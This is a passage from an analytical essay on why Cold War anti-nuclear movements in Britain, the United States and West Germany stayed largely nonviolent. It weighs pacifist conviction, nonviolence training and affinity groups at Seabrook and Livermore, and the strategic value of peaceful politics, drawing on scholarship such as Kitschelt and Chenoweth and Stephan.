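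Others in the Committee treated nonviolence as a method for a different reason. A member described their view in a 1962 article for the magazine *Anarchy*, which the website libcom later posted as *Non-Violence as a Reading of History* (2016). They thought violence would be a disaster for now, because the police had far greater numbers and could call on the army. Nonviolence would build up the movement until it was strong enough to meet the state with violence if necessary. They also argued that no nonviolent revolution had ever succeeded. The pacifists replied that there had to be a first time, especially with nuclear war in prospect. The member who wrote the article expected hundreds of millions to die, including himself and his readers, unless someone changed the country's course. So even people who expected disaster and accepted violence in theory were not arguing for using it yet.

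Calling these people believers in "tactical" nonviolence hides how much they differed. *A Dangerous Idea* (Slate, 2020) makes the same point about the American civil rights movement, where people who called nonviolence a tactic were lumped together however much they disagreed. Russell's reason for nonviolence would no longer have applied if the government had become more ruthless, and the revolutionaries' reason would no longer have applied if the movement had become more powerful. A pacifist's reason would have applied in either case.

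In 1961 these differences hardly affected the demonstrations, because everyone agreed on what to do. The Committee asked people to avoid slogans and provocation, and to come only if they accepted its nonviolent discipline. On 18 February thousands sat down outside the Ministry of Defence, and the police left them alone. On 29 April the police arrested 826 people in Parliament Square. Before the next big sit-down, on 17 September, a court ordered leading members to promise good behaviour. Thirty-two refused and went to prison, including Russell, who was 89. At least 12,000 people came to central London despite a police ban, and the police arrested 1,314. Demonstrators accused the police of brutality but did not attack them.

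The Committee then tried to move its protests from city streets to the bases. It planned to put people on the runways at Wethersfield and other airfields on 9 December, but the police raided its office beforehand and arrested six organisers, and a bus company cancelled the coaches at the last minute. About 5,000 people took part across the country, and the police arrested some 850. In February 1962 a court sent five of the six organisers to prison for eighteen months and the sixth, Helen Allegranza, for a year. McMaster University's *Fused, Fizzing, and Ready to Go Off* reports that Russell called for a sit-down of 7,000 people that September, had to cancel it for lack of support, and resigned from the Committee the following January.

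Russell (1969), in a later volume of his autobiography, wrote that his colleagues took September's success as the certain promise of a mass movement and then saw December only as a discouragement, when they should have consolidated. One might expect some people to turn to violence after a defeat like this, with leaders in prison and war apparently near, but most of them went home. The revolutionaries' own theory can explain their restraint without pacifism, because they thought violence was for a movement strong enough to face the state, and theirs was getting weaker.

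Those who stayed did become more radical. Carroll (2011) interviewed 24 former members for *'Fill the jails'* and found that changing arguments over the limits of nonviolent direct action pushed the campaign that way. Diana Shelley, a member of the London committee, said it became "less non-violent" as it took up causes other than the bomb. In 1963 members calling themselves Spies for Peace published details of the government's secret bunkers. Randle and another former organiser, Pat Pottle, later helped the Soviet spy George Blake escape from prison. Both acts broke Gandhi's rule that protesters should act openly, but neither was meant to hurt anyone. The Committee dissolved in October 1968.

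### How many were pacifists

Absolute pacifists were a small minority in Britain. When the government registered men for service in the Second World War, conscientious objectors were usually less than 1 per cent of those who registered and seldom more than 2 per cent, according to Walter. He also wrote that CND "has never been a pacifist body". A large share of its supporters backed it because of the hydrogen bomb, and many refused to be called pacifists. The wider peace movement of the 1950s also included the communist-controlled British Peace Committee. Barnett and Smith, in *‘Peace with a Capital P’*, describe a movement of several sections, each with its own meaning for "peace", and show that the Peace Pledge Union tried to keep its distance from the communists.

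Turnout at the marches and the early sit-downs also suggests that pacifists were few. Thousands of people marched at Easter, but barely a hundred would sit down at a missile base. This is only a rough guide, since a pacifist might fear prison and a non-pacifist might not, but pacifists were also few in the Committee of 100, even among people prepared to face arrest. Robert Milsom, commenting on a draft of the *Anarchy* article, said that most of the Committee's supporters believed nonviolence was morally good but did not naturally react nonviolently when provoked. Carroll likewise found that many members came from left-wing, progressive or anarchist backgrounds.

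But people can have strong moral feelings about killing without being pacifists. When CND held its first public meeting in February 1958, 5,000 people filled Central Hall in Westminster and several overflow halls. International Socialism reports that they gave their loudest applause to speakers who condemned the bomb outright on moral grounds. Someone who cheered those speeches might have supported the war against Hitler and still have found murdering a British official repulsive. The belief that murder is wrong probably restrained more marchers than pacifism did. But it can't explain much about why this movement stayed nonviolent, because most people in violent movements grew up with the same belief.

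### When followers do not share the founder's creed

Gandhi's campaigns show that a leader's convictions are not enough to keep a movement peaceful. In February 1922, police fired on a crowd of his supporters at Chauri Chaura in northern India. The crowd burned the police station and killed 22 policemen, although volunteers in the campaign were supposed to pledge nonviolence. Gandhi called off the national campaign within days. When the British arrested him and other leaders at the start of the Quit India campaign in August 1942, crowds tore up railway lines, attacked police stations and killed some officials. The member who wrote the *Anarchy* article thought other Indians had used Gandhi's principle as a successful tactic and then discarded it.

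Indians were fighting foreign rule, and the police had shot into crowds many times. The British disarmament campaigners faced rough handling and prison but no massacre, so they never had to stay nonviolent under comparable conditions. Chauri Chaura does show that leaders matter, since Gandhi was able to stop the campaign. But by then the policemen were already dead, and in 1942 he was in prison and could do nothing.

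Defenders of the pacifist explanation can reply that a movement's rules need not reflect the beliefs of most of its members. Suppose one campaigner in twenty will leave if anyone is hurt, while the rest are content to protest peacefully. A rule against hurting people is then the easiest way to keep everyone together, because the other nineteen give up little by accepting it. If the strict minority also calls the protest and writes the leaflet, it can make the rule a condition of coming, as the Committee of 100 did. People who join later learn the rule as the way things are done. Mandy Carter, who worked for the War Resisters League, credited the League and the Quakers with giving her the "philosophical underpinning" that kept her committed to nonviolence for 32 years. She said that protesters who damaged property and ran away in the late 1960s did so partly because they lacked such an introduction.

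The Aldermaston march shows how far this influence reached. The pacifists who planned it could not persuade most marchers to break the law. CND largely took the march over and, from 1959, reversed the route so that it ended in London, which Walter saw as a retreat from direct action to ordinary demonstration. But CND kept the rule against violence. Pacifists were thus much better at setting a limit that others already found acceptable than at getting them to do more. It is hard to say how many people the rule kept from violence, because the Committee's best-documented quarrels were about how far direct action should go, and none concerned a plan to attack anyone.

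A determined minority can also make a movement tolerate killing, as ETA's supporters did at Lemóniz. No armed group competed with the pacifists in the British disarmament movement for the crowd's loyalty.

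## The view that rules, training and organisation kept it peaceful

Pacifists could write a rule against violence, but thousands of protesters who were not pacifists had to follow it while police dragged their friends away. Many former protesters say their preparation helped them do so. The organisers of large blockades trained people, divided them into small groups, gave them written rules and arranged help in jail. If this preparation kept the protests peaceful, each protester's private beliefs matter less. Even people who accept violence in theory will probably stay calm if they have practised being arrested and are sitting among people who know them.

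American protesters developed this method at nuclear power stations before they used it widely against nuclear weapons. Their model was the 1977 occupation of a construction site at Seabrook, New Hampshire. That protest was against nuclear power, so it is not direct evidence about people who feared nuclear war, but campaigners were using the same methods at weapons laboratories and missile bases within five years.

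### How the Seabrook occupation worked

In August 1976 an electricity company began building two large reactors at Seabrook, a coastal town of 5,700 people that had voted 768 to 632 against them at a town meeting. Residents and 14 other citizens' groups had formed the Clamshell Alliance the month before to stop the project.

Training began before the Clamshell Alliance existed. In April 1976 the Quakers' American Friends Service Committee sent a trainer to meet some people who were considering a protest, several of whom doubted that it had to be entirely nonviolent. Clamshell Alliance's *Here's what happened as I recall it* (2025), the trainer's memoir, describes how the group acted out a demonstration. Some played protesters, others police, and the rest members of the public watching on television. The trainer thought the exercise proved that violence would cost them the sympathy of people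 in New Hampshire.

The alliance soon required training for everyone who meant to break the law. The trainer prepared the first group in a single night, and police arrested 18 people on 1 August 1976 and 180 more three weeks later. After that the trainer taught other trainers, so that each New England state would have its own. By the following spring, according to The Harvard Crimson, pairs of one man and one woman who had taken part in the August protests were leading five-hour sessions for 15 to 20 people. Trainees practised facing hecklers and police, and learned how to go limp and how to live outdoors for several days. They also spent a lot of time on what to expect from the courts, so that nobody would panic at a sentence and the group would stick together.

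Each training session produced an affinity group, which stayed together throughout the protest. Clamshell Alliance's *Seabrook* (2024), an account by participants, gives the usual size as eight to fifteen people. The group carried its own food and tents. One member was a medic, another dealt with reporters, and a third watched for people trying to cause trouble. A support person stayed off the site to avoid arrest. A "spoke" took the group's agreed view to a central decision-making body and brought back its answer. Marshals helped keep the march in order.

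The alliance printed nine rules for occupiers and announced that nobody could change them during the protest. *Did Pacifists Block Militant Action?* (Perkins, 1977), a furious article by a former member, lists seven. Everyone had to have training, and nobody could damage the company's property, bring drugs or alcohol, run, move around after dark or break through police lines. In any confrontation, occupiers had to sit down.

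Most of these rules are practical more than moral. A running crowd frightens the police and cannot hear instructions, and in the dark nobody can see who threw something. The alliance also gave its plans to the police, the National Guard and the company in advance, which made surprises less likely on both sides.

This preparation was tested before anyone reached the site. Two days before the protest, Governor Meldrim Thomson called it a "thinly disguised act of terrorism", and the state's leading newspaper ran a banner headline about leftists hoping for violence. Then Thomson and the company agreed to let protesters occupy everything except a newly fenced 40-acre compound. On 30 April about 2,000 people walked onto the site while 300 state troopers watched from behind the fence. The Harvard Crimson's reporter saw the troopers smile as they threw back stray frisbees. The next day Thomson told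 the protesters to leave, and police arrested 1,414 of those who stayed.

The state was much less prepared than the protesters. Hundreds of those arrested spent the night in buses and trucks without food or water, and many waited 14 hours to see a judge. One court set bail at $100 and another nearby set it at $250. Most refused to pay, because people who paid would leave the others with less bargaining power. A week later the state was still holding 880 protesters in National Guard armouries, and it released the last 550 or so without bail on 13 May. Poster House's *Seabrook Occupation & Restoration* attributes the release to the cost of keeping them.

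The arrests had broken up many affinity groups, so the prisoners formed new ones and kept holding meetings. They ran workshops on energy and put on talent shows, one of which National Guardsmen judged. More than a hundred supporters camped nearby to bring the prisoners food and carry messages to their friends and employers.

A crowd can turn violent without anyone planning it. A rumour spreads, a policeman hits someone, or a stranger throws a stone and others feel anonymous enough to copy him. At Seabrook, a spoke could check the rumour, the protesters had rehearsed being provoked, and a stranger with a stone would have stood out. Jail is also likely to make people bitter, but the Seabrook prisoners had company, legal advice and something to do. The training was much less suited to stopping someone from going home and planning an attack on an engineer.

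### Livermore and Greenham Common

Protesters in California used the same structure against the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear warheads. Activists in Berkeley founded the Livermore Action Group in October 1981, and its affinity groups sent spokespeople to a council that made the main decisions about protests (Ets-Hokin, 2022, *Finding aid to the Livermore Action Group records*).

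The group's largest blockade began before dawn on 21 June 1982. Stallone (1982) reported in *Blockading the Bombmakers* that people sat down in the road in waves. Whenever the police cleared one line, another formed further along, and the officers had to repeat the procedure in front of cameras and legal observers. Supporters called "minglers" joined each line and slipped away before the arrests. Most highway patrol officers used little force, though Stallone saw others push people and twist their wrists unnecessarily. By early afternoon the police had arrested 1,332 of about 4,000 protesters, and they arrested 89 more the next day. (Ets-Hokin gives a total of 1,360.) The authorities reduced the charges to jaywalking and released everyone within three days.

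The courts were harsher the next year. In June 1983 police arrested about 1,100 people at the laboratory, and the county held them in tents for two weeks. *Livermore, thirty years on* (2012), written by one of the prisoners for Waging Nonviolence, explains that most could have left sooner by accepting two years' probation. They refused because probation would have kept them away from further protests, and the authorities eventually dropped the probation demand.

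Other Californian protesters got much closer to the weapons in March 1983, when some of them walked onto Vandenberg Air Force Base, where the Air Force tested missiles. They had all rehearsed what they would do in jail. FoundSF's *The Second Vandenberg Air Force Base Blockade, March 1983* reports that about fifty reached the Minuteman missile silos, while others kept workers out of a missile assembly building for nearly half an hour.

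In England, the women's peace camp at Greenham Common relied less on formal rules. It began in September 1981, when a few dozen people, nearly all of them women, walked from Cardiff to the American air base that was to house cruise missiles. Some stayed, and early in 1982 they decided that only women could live at the camp, partly because some expected men to react aggressively when bailiffs came to evict the camp. On 12 December 1982 about 30,000 women joined hands around the nine-mile fence. On New Year's Day 44 women climbed in and danced on a half-built silo, and a court sent 36 of them to prison.

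No central body controlled the camp. Women lived in separate groups at different gates and made decisions by talking until they agreed. Many had attended nonviolence workshops, but a woman who had never seen a handbook could arrive for a day and join in. Greenham therefore suggests that compulsory training was not essential, at least in a community with strong shared expectations. American women took up the idea of a camp, and the *Resource Handbook* for the one at the Seneca Army Depot in New York State names Greenham as an inspiration.

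Protesters wrote most of the accounts of these blockades and may have left out minor scuffles. But The Harvard Crimson's report on Seabrook also describes a peaceful crowd, and politicians who had predicted terrorism had a strong motive to publicise any attack on a policeman. Police made thousands of arrests at Seabrook and Livermore, so a serious assault would have been hard to hide.

The historian Barbara Epstein was also jailed after a Livermore blockade. In *Political Protest and Cultural Revolution* (1991), she argues that outsiders misunderstand such protests if they see them only as a way to pressure governments. The participants wanted a whole society based on equality and nonviolence, and they tried to live that way in their affinity groups and in jail. This makes it hard to separate organisation from conviction. The rules came from people with strong beliefs. Seabrook's first trainer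 had learned from activists who worked with Martin Luther King's organisation in the South, and Quakers had asked for the first workshop. Organisation gave such people a way to pass on their habits in an afternoon.

### Five kinds of internal brake

Researchers on extremism have studied restraint in much more violent groups. *The internal brakes on violent escalation* (Busher, Holbrook and Macklin, 2018) starts from the observation that few groups, if any, commit as much violence as they could. Police and public opinion partly explain this, and the paper sets out to describe what members themselves do to limit their group's violence.

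They chose three British cases that differed as much as possible in ideology and violence. The jihadist case covered British supporters of Al-Qaeda and Islamic State, and arguments among Al-Qaeda's leaders. The extreme-right case was the British National Party of the 1990s and its violent offshoot, Combat 18. The third was the animal liberation movement from the mid-1970s. The researchers searched memoirs, movement magazines, court records and interviews for occasions when members warned against going further, tried to stop others, or criticised them afterwards. They sorted these practices into categories and went through fifteen versions before settling on five "logics", each containing several kinds of brake.

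Busher and colleagues did not study anti-nuclear groups, so the matches in the last column of the table are a new application of their scheme, not their findings.

| Logic | Why members hold back | Example from the three cases | Comparable anti-nuclear practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | More violence would fail or cost too much | British National Party members decided they could not beat anti-fascists in street fights | Trainees at the 1976 workshop played television viewers and saw how violence would look to them |
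| Moral | Some acts or targets are wrong | Al-Qaeda's leaders listed people whom fighters should not normally attack | The Clamshell founding statement endorsed methods that "put life before property" |
| Ego maintenance | "We are not that kind of group" | Animal liberationists compared themselves with Gandhi and King | A Seabrook protester told the Sun Journal that they knew they were "passionately committed to nonviolence" |
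| Outgroup definition | Opponents are not all enemies | Far-right activists regretted attacking left-wing newspaper sellers | Protesters threw frisbees with troopers and let Guardsmen judge their talent show |
| Organisational | The group's structure and habits make violence less likely | Moderates used an animal liberation magazine to criticise violent tactics | Training, affinity groups and unalterable rules |

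The organisational brakes that Busher and colleagues list include appointing stewards, talking to the police before and during a demonstration, watching how much members drink and coaching them not to overreact. The Clamshell Alliance did all of this at Seabrook. Another brake on the list is members' ties to people outside the group, because militants who have cut themselves off from friends, family and work hear fewer objections and have less to lose. The supporters who carried messages to the prisoners' employers helped the prisoners keep such ties.

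The researchers also sorted brakes by how close they are to the moment of violence, from planning a campaign, through planning a particular protest, to the confrontation itself. The Clamshell Alliance had a brake at each stage. Its founding statement committed the whole campaign to nonviolence, the training prepared people for one occupation, and the rule about sitting down covered what to do when a policeman charged.

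But the scheme is a vocabulary for describing restraint, and it was not designed to measure how well any brake works. In *How the "Internal Brakes" on Violent Escalation Work and Fail*, Busher, Holbrook and Macklin (2021) add that they never meant to explain fully why the groups weren't more violent. A long list of anti-nuclear brakes therefore does not prove that those brakes kept the movement peaceful. They also defined the militant groups they studied as ones in which a significant proportion of members had been willing to use or support some violence. Few disarmament groups fit that description, so practices that restrain people already prepared to injure others may have had few such people to restrain at Livermore.

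A visible brake on violence can even be a bad sign. CREST, the British research centre that published a summary of the work, warns against using the typology as a checklist, because members may be arguing for restraint in response to others pushing for more violence. At Seabrook, the organisers needed a rule against damaging the company's property because some protesters wanted to cut the fence.

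### The quarrel over the fence

Many people did want to cut the fence. *The Grapes of Rath*, by a member of the Clamshell Alliance's coordinating committee, describes how the argument split the alliance. Both sides could cite the founding statement's phrase about putting life before property. Supporters said that cutting a fence to stop a dangerous reactor put life first, and some thought protesters had to destroy property to challenge the greater destruction caused by nuclear power. Some opponents considered property damage a form of violence, while others, including the author, thought it would lose the alliance public support.

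The alliance made decisions by consensus, so a proposal could not pass while any group firmly objected. This had worked while everyone agreed on the basic plan, but it could not settle a dispute in which both sides were sure they were right. In 1978 New Hampshire's attorney general, Thomas Rath, who knew about the division from police spies, took advantage of it by offering the alliance a legal rally on the site if it cancelled the mass occupation planned for 24 June.

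The coordinating committee consulted local groups and refused Rath's offer. News reports then warned of terrorists from other states, and frightened residents asked the alliance to accept. All but one of the landowners who had lent fields for camping and assembly withdrew permission, and the organisers doubted that they could keep the protest orderly without those fields. At a long emergency meeting, the committee reluctantly accepted the offer, this time without properly consulting the people it represented.

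About 18,000 people came to the rally and left on time, but many activists felt betrayed, and the alliance never recovered. The author thinks it would have fallen apart anyway. Fear of violence damaged the alliance more than any violence had, and a procedure meant to give everyone a voice led to a decision that many members had no say in.

In October 1979 a breakaway group, the Coalition for Direct Action at Seabrook, tried for three days to get through the fence. Police drove its members back with Mace and tear gas. The Harvard Crimson's *Clamshell Coalition Agrees on Tactics* reports that the alliance then met at Brown University to repair the split and agreed to support any protest that did not involve "violence against people".

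The rule against damaging property had collapsed within three years, but the militants and the moderates could still agree not to hurt anyone. Consensus decision-making may have helped preserve the stricter rule for a while, because anyone who wanted to change it needed everyone else to agree. But consensus protects whichever rule a group starts with, so a group that began by accepting violence would find it just as hard to give up.

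The women at Greenham cut the base's fence far more often, and in October 1983 they pulled down several miles of it. This did not lead them to attack people, so whether the Clamshell moderates were right to fear escalation depends on whether property damage more generally leads to violence.

The mass blockades at Livermore ended without a comparable split. Turnout was lower in 1983, and the organisers held no blockade the next year because they feared it would be a weak repeat of 1982. Groups that lose members sometimes turn to more extreme methods to get attention. The Livermore Action Group instead put more of its effort into organising and education, according to FoundSF's *Livermore Action Group Adopts New Strategy, Fall 1983*. It dissolved in 1985.

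### Did the rules only attract peaceful people?

People who agreed to five hours of nonviolence training probably already had little wish to attack the police. If so, the training has been credited with restraint they had before it began. Organisers also asked unsuitable people to stay away, as the Committee of 100 had done in its *Nonviolence Advice to Demonstrators*.

Perkins's article is the best evidence for this objection. He and his friends wanted an "open occupation", which people could join without training. The alliance's regional action committee approved the idea by a large majority, but the coordinating committee overruled it, and Perkins's group walked out. Before the April 1977 occupation they offered to come as an independent group, without training. The organisers told them they would get no legal help, no information and no vote. Perkins was also disgusted that trainees rehearsed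 handing over fence-cutters to the police. A writer from *Fifth Estate*, the anarchist newspaper that printed Perkins's article, put these complaints to the alliance's spokesman, Harvey Wasserman. Wasserman admitted that the alliance had excluded groups and cooperated with the police, and suggested that anyone who wanted a violent demonstration could hold their own.

The objection has good replies. Some people who came to the 1976 workshop were undecided about nonviolence, and the trainer thought role-play had persuaded them. One workshop remembered by the person who ran it is thin evidence, but the change is plausible because the exercise showed people how their protest would look to others. Rehearsal can also help people who are already peaceful stay calm while a policeman twists their wrist. Waging Nonviolence describes a young man at Livermore in 1983 who told the judge that he had joined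 the blockade "as a lark", because his friends were going, but that two weeks in the tents had made him an anti-nuclear activist. He had not joined out of conviction, though nothing suggests that he had been inclined to violence.

The rules may also have worked partly by selecting who took part. The Clamshell Alliance turned away people who would not accept them, which left anyone looking for a fight without a large crowd to hide in, free lawyers or a claim to speak for the movement. A peaceful majority without such rules may have to put up with a violent minority, as the marchers against Lemóniz did when some of the crowd chanted for ETA.

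A fairer test would compare similar protests with and without the rules. Two protests at Seabrook come close. In 1977 about 2,000 trained people occupied the site without a fight, while in 1979 people who had rejected the ban on property damage struggled with police at the fence for three days. But the police had agreed to let the earlier protesters in, and the later group was mostly the people keenest on confrontation, so it is unclear how much of the difference was due to the rules.

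Rules reach only people who take part, so even a perfect set could not have stopped the Litton bombers or Norman Mayer. Training is a much better explanation for why a crowd of thousands did not riot than for why so few individuals planned a killing on their own. The Seabrook militants had rejected the alliance's rules, despised its leaders and been gassed by the police, yet they too defended their actions by insisting that they attacked property and not people. The alliance's training cannot account for that limit, since the militants kept to it after abandoning the training.

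## The view that peaceful politics offered more than violence

The Seabrook militants rejected the alliance's rules but still targeted a fence rather than people. They may have seen no use in hurting anyone. According to the strategic explanation, disarmament campaigners stayed peaceful because they expected to achieve more that way. This explanation rests on the claims that campaigners in democracies could vote, lobby and win over powerful allies, and that violence would have done almost nothing to get rid of the weapons. Either claim could be true without the other. Someone with no vote and no allies may still see that a bomb would be useless, and someone with both may think that a bomb would speed things up.

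### Parties, referendums and treaties

Campaigners in the late 1950s put much of their effort into political parties. CND's leaders concentrated on the Labour Party, and in October 1960 its conference voted for Britain to give up nuclear weapons whatever other countries did. The party's leader, Hugh Gaitskell, persuaded the conference to reverse the vote a year later. In West Germany, the Social Democrats led a campaign in 1958 against nuclear arms for the West German forces. The Constitutional Court blocked their planned local referendums that July, and the party then dropped the campaign. Nehring (2005) argues that although both movements claimed to speak for humanity, each belonged firmly to its own country's political system and traditions. By the end of 1961 both movements had lost the argument inside the party they relied on, but their supporters kept marching.

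The 1963 test-ban treaty was the first big result campaigners could point to. Meyer notes that it followed a large international movement against testing and gave the marchers much less than they had asked for. The treaty still allowed underground tests, and the number of tests rose afterwards. But it dealt with the fallout that had first alarmed so many people.

The Nuclear Weapons Freeze gave American campaigners a proposal they could put on the ballot. Meyer argues that governments had defeated earlier campaigns by replacing the fear of nuclear war with the fear of nuclear-armed opponents. The Freeze proposal addressed that fear by limiting American weapons only if the Soviet Union accepted the same limits. Wisconsin voters approved it in September 1982, and in November it passed in eight of the nine states that voted on it, losing only in Arizona.

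These votes were not binding, since states and cities have no authority over nuclear weapons. Congress could do a little more. The House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution in August 1982 by 204 votes to 202, then passed one in May 1983 by 278 to 149 after amendments weakened it. Later that month the House voted to release money for the MX, a new missile with ten warheads. The Senate rejected the freeze that October by 58 to 40.

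The campaign also had respectable supporters. In May 1983 the American Catholic bishops published a pastoral letter supporting much the same agreement as the Freeze. Doctors, scientists and former officials made similar arguments. If Meyer is right that these movements grow when experts who have lost a policy argument turn to the public, every large campaign had some insiders on its side. Bishops and senators would have dropped the Freeze if its members had started shooting people, so campaigners had a lot to lose from violence even if the police never caught them.

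In December 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It required both countries to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. These included the American cruise and Pershing II missiles and the Soviet SS-20s, which the marchers of the early 1980s had opposed.

### The dispute over credit

It is hard to tell how much of this the movement caused. Officials rarely admit that protesters changed their minds, least of all about national security, so Meyer thinks interviews and memoirs are poor evidence. He proposes looking for changes in policy that are hard to explain without the protests. One is that the United States built fewer MX missiles and B-1 bombers than planned, and more slowly. Another is a change in what American leaders said. Reagan's defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, had asked Congress for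 forces able to "prevail" in a nuclear war, but in January 1984 Reagan told Congress that such a war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Meyer also believes the protests pushed the administration back towards arms control, and that this gave Gorbachev room to continue his reforms. He acknowledges that military spending rose and NATO installed its missiles during the same years.

Supporters of the missiles instead credit the INF Treaty to NATO's firmness. In November 1981 Reagan offered to cancel the American missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. Soviet negotiators refused, and they walked out of the talks when the first missiles arrived two years later, but Gorbachev eventually agreed to much the same bargain. In this view, the protesters had tried to give away the only thing NATO had to trade. Wittner gives the protesters far more credit, arguing that Reagan made the offer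 partly to calm European opinion and that Gorbachev took many of his ideas from Western peace groups and scientists.

Both accounts may be partly right. Protest could have led Reagan to make the offer, and the missiles could have given Moscow a reason to accept it. But the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States did, which is odd if it was simply trading one threat for another. Gorbachev's change of mind probably mattered more than pressure from the protests or the missiles, and it is harder to say who changed his mind.

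What campaigners could see at the time explains their restraint better than who deserved the credit in 1987. In 1982 they won almost every referendum and came within two votes of winning in the House, so canvassing looked worthwhile. It looked much less so by the end of 1984, after Reagan had won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported the freeze.

### Open and closed states

The political scientist Herbert Kitschelt argued that a country's institutions shape how its people protest. His *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986) compared the movements against nuclear power in France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. He chose a single issue to keep other factors similar. The movements opposed the same technology, attracted similar kinds of people, and faced much the same alliance of industry and officials, so the political systems were a likely reason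 for any differences in how they behaved.

He sorted the four states along two dimensions. The input dimension is how easily new demands can reach the people who make decisions. A state is more open if it has several parties, a legislature that can act independently of the government, and officials who listen to outside groups. The output dimension is how well the state can carry out the policies it adopts. A state is stronger if it is centralised, has a lot of control over industry, and has courts that seldom interfere.

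| Country | Input | Output | Main methods of protest | Effect on nuclear-power policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Open | Strong | Working through parties and official procedures | Substantial change |
| United States | Open | Weak | Lobbying, public hearings, lawsuits and referendums | Some change, much deadlock |
| France | Closed | Strong | Mass demonstrations and site occupations | Limited reforms from above |
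| West Germany | Closed | Weak | Both kinds | Deadlock |

Protesters in the two closed states used more confrontational methods, while those in Sweden and the United States worked mostly through existing institutions. Kitschelt saw the same pattern in the student movements of the late 1960s, which were more militant and bitter in West Germany and France. The fighting at Brokdorf and Malville also fits his result. But he was explaining confrontation, which includes peaceful marches and sit-ins, so his findings are only indirect evidence about injuries and killings. The Seabrook occupation, for example, was a confrontational protest in an open state, and nobody was hurt.

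Other scholars disagreed about how to classify the countries. Kriesi, in *The Political Opportunity Structure of New Social Movements*, considers West Germany's institutions fairly open because it is a federal state with strong courts. He attributes the harsher conflicts there to the authorities' habit of excluding and repressing challengers, a habit he traces to the country's past. Amenta and Young (1999), in *Democratic States and Social Movements*, dispute the American classification. They argue that the American system favours people who want to stop something, because Congress, the president and the courts can each block the others, but most protesters want the government to do something new. Amenta and Young therefore expect American protest to be less accommodating than protest in other rich democracies, though they concede that little comparative research exists to test this.

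This argument fits the Freeze quite well. A freeze required the agreement of the House, the Senate, the president and the Soviet government. Opponents of the MX missile only had to persuade enough members of Congress to cut its funding, and they got part of what they wanted.

People often lost even where they could use peaceful channels. *Political Frames and Legal Activity* found a good deal of litigation against nuclear power in the United States, West Germany and France, but Kitschelt found no case where an American or West German appeal court had permanently revoked a reactor's licence. *The Conflict over Nuclear Energy*, which uses his idea of openness, concludes that neither critical public opinion nor large protests were enough to change policy. Kolb's *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements* examined 18 countries in the period before the 1986 Chernobyl accident and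 found that results also depended on whether the movement's goal was viable and whether elites disagreed. A lawsuit may keep people peaceful for years whether or not it succeeds, because they can hope to win at the next hearing.

Applying Kitschelt's explanation to nuclear weapons raises a bigger problem. In all these countries, defence policy was more closed to outside influence than electricity policy. Meyer points out that even judges and most members of Congress have at best an indirect influence on nuclear weapons policy. By Kitschelt's reasoning, disarmament campaigners should have been more confrontational than opponents of reactors, but on the whole they were less so. In West Germany in February 1981, part of the crowd at the Brokdorf reactor protest attacked police lines. That October, under the same government, at least 250,000 people rallied peacefully in Bonn against the new missiles.

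West Germany's institutions did not change between February and October. Karapin's *Protest Politics in Germany* compares nine conflicts within that one country, with methods ranging from ordinary participation to violent militancy, and explains the differences mainly by how protesters, parties and officials dealt with one another. Rucht, in *Campaigns, skirmishes and battles*, also studied the movements against nuclear power in the United States, France and West Germany, and concluded that the idea of political opportunity structures was too simple to explain their choice of methods. Open channels therefore help explain why so many people campaigned within the system, but they are much less useful for explaining why those who were shut out did not hurt anyone.

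### What an attack could have achieved

Opponents of a reactor could name one site and one company, and the company needed to finish building before it could earn anything. Opponents of nuclear weapons had no such target. By the mid-1980s there were about 70,000 warheads in silos, submarines, bombers and bunkers, guarded by soldiers with orders to shoot. Destroying a few would have removed a tiny fraction of the total, and the factories could have made more. Destroying the factories would not have solved the problem either, because, as Schell pointed out, nobody could destroy the underlying physics.

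The people in charge were almost as easy to replace. Three Soviet leaders died in office between November 1982 and March 1985. Soviet policy on the missiles hardly changed after the first two deaths, but it changed enormously after the third, when Gorbachev took over. A new leader could make a great difference, but an assassin cannot choose the successor, and very few people in the West predicted what Gorbachev would do. Trying to kill a leader may also strengthen the leader's side. After John Hinckley, who had no political motive, shot and wounded Reagan in March 1981, the president's approval ratings rose and his military build-up went ahead.

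An attack could also have made war more likely. A Pershing II fired from West Germany could reach its target within minutes, and Soviet planners worried that the United States might try to kill their leaders before they could respond. American planners had similar fears about missiles launched from submarines close to the coast. In a crisis, the assassination of a president or the bombing of an early-warning station might have looked like the start of a war. Ondaatje's point about sabotage therefore applies to some attacks on people too. ETA did not run this risk by shooting an engineer.

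The argument applies strongly to presidents, generals and missile crews, but weakly to the managers of a firm that made guidance equipment or to the physicists at Livermore. There were not many experienced warhead designers, and a few murders might have frightened some of them into other work, as threats drove employees away from Spain's Lemóniz nuclear power station. The best reply is that governments cared much more about their weapons than Spain cared about Lemóniz. Neither superpower was likely to stop developing weapons while the other continued just because its scientists needed bodyguards. That seems right, but nobody tried to scare off warhead designers with murders, so there is no evidence either way.

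Because campaigners could not remove the weapons themselves, they had to persuade other people to do it. Meyer describes tactics as messages that should encourage supporters, win over bystanders and show the authorities that more may follow. He thinks violence against people or property provokes opposition and repression. He states this as a general rule, without figures, but it fits the experience of the opponents of Lemóniz, who found it harder to talk about reactors once public discussion had turned to ETA.

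### The comparison of 323 campaigns

The best-known figures on whether violence works come from Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan. Chenoweth did not expect their finding that nonviolent resistance succeeded more often than violent resistance. According to Harvard Gazette's *Why nonviolent resistance beats violent force in effecting social political change* (2019), Chenoweth had studied terrorism, civil war and revolutions, and arrived at Harvard in 2006 suspecting that only armed force had ever brought about major change. A workshop then prompted the idea of proving that violent resistance succeeded more often. Nobody had studied the question systematically, so Chenoweth and Stephan began collecting data.

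In their 2008 paper *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Stephan and Chenoweth examined 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006. They counted a campaign as a success if it achieved its stated aim within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the outcome. They counted campaigns that won only large concessions separately, as limited successes. Major nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and violent ones 26 per cent.

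Stephan and Chenoweth offer two main reasons why nonviolent campaigns succeed more often than violent ones. More people are willing to join a peaceful campaign, which puts more pressure on the government. And when a government attacks unarmed people, it may lose support at home and abroad, whereas it can easily justify shooting back at guerrillas. Among campaigns that governments violently repressed, the nonviolent ones were more than six times as likely to succeed fully. Stephan and Chenoweth also expected soldiers and police to be more likely to change sides when they faced unarmed crowds, but they found no statistically significant effect.

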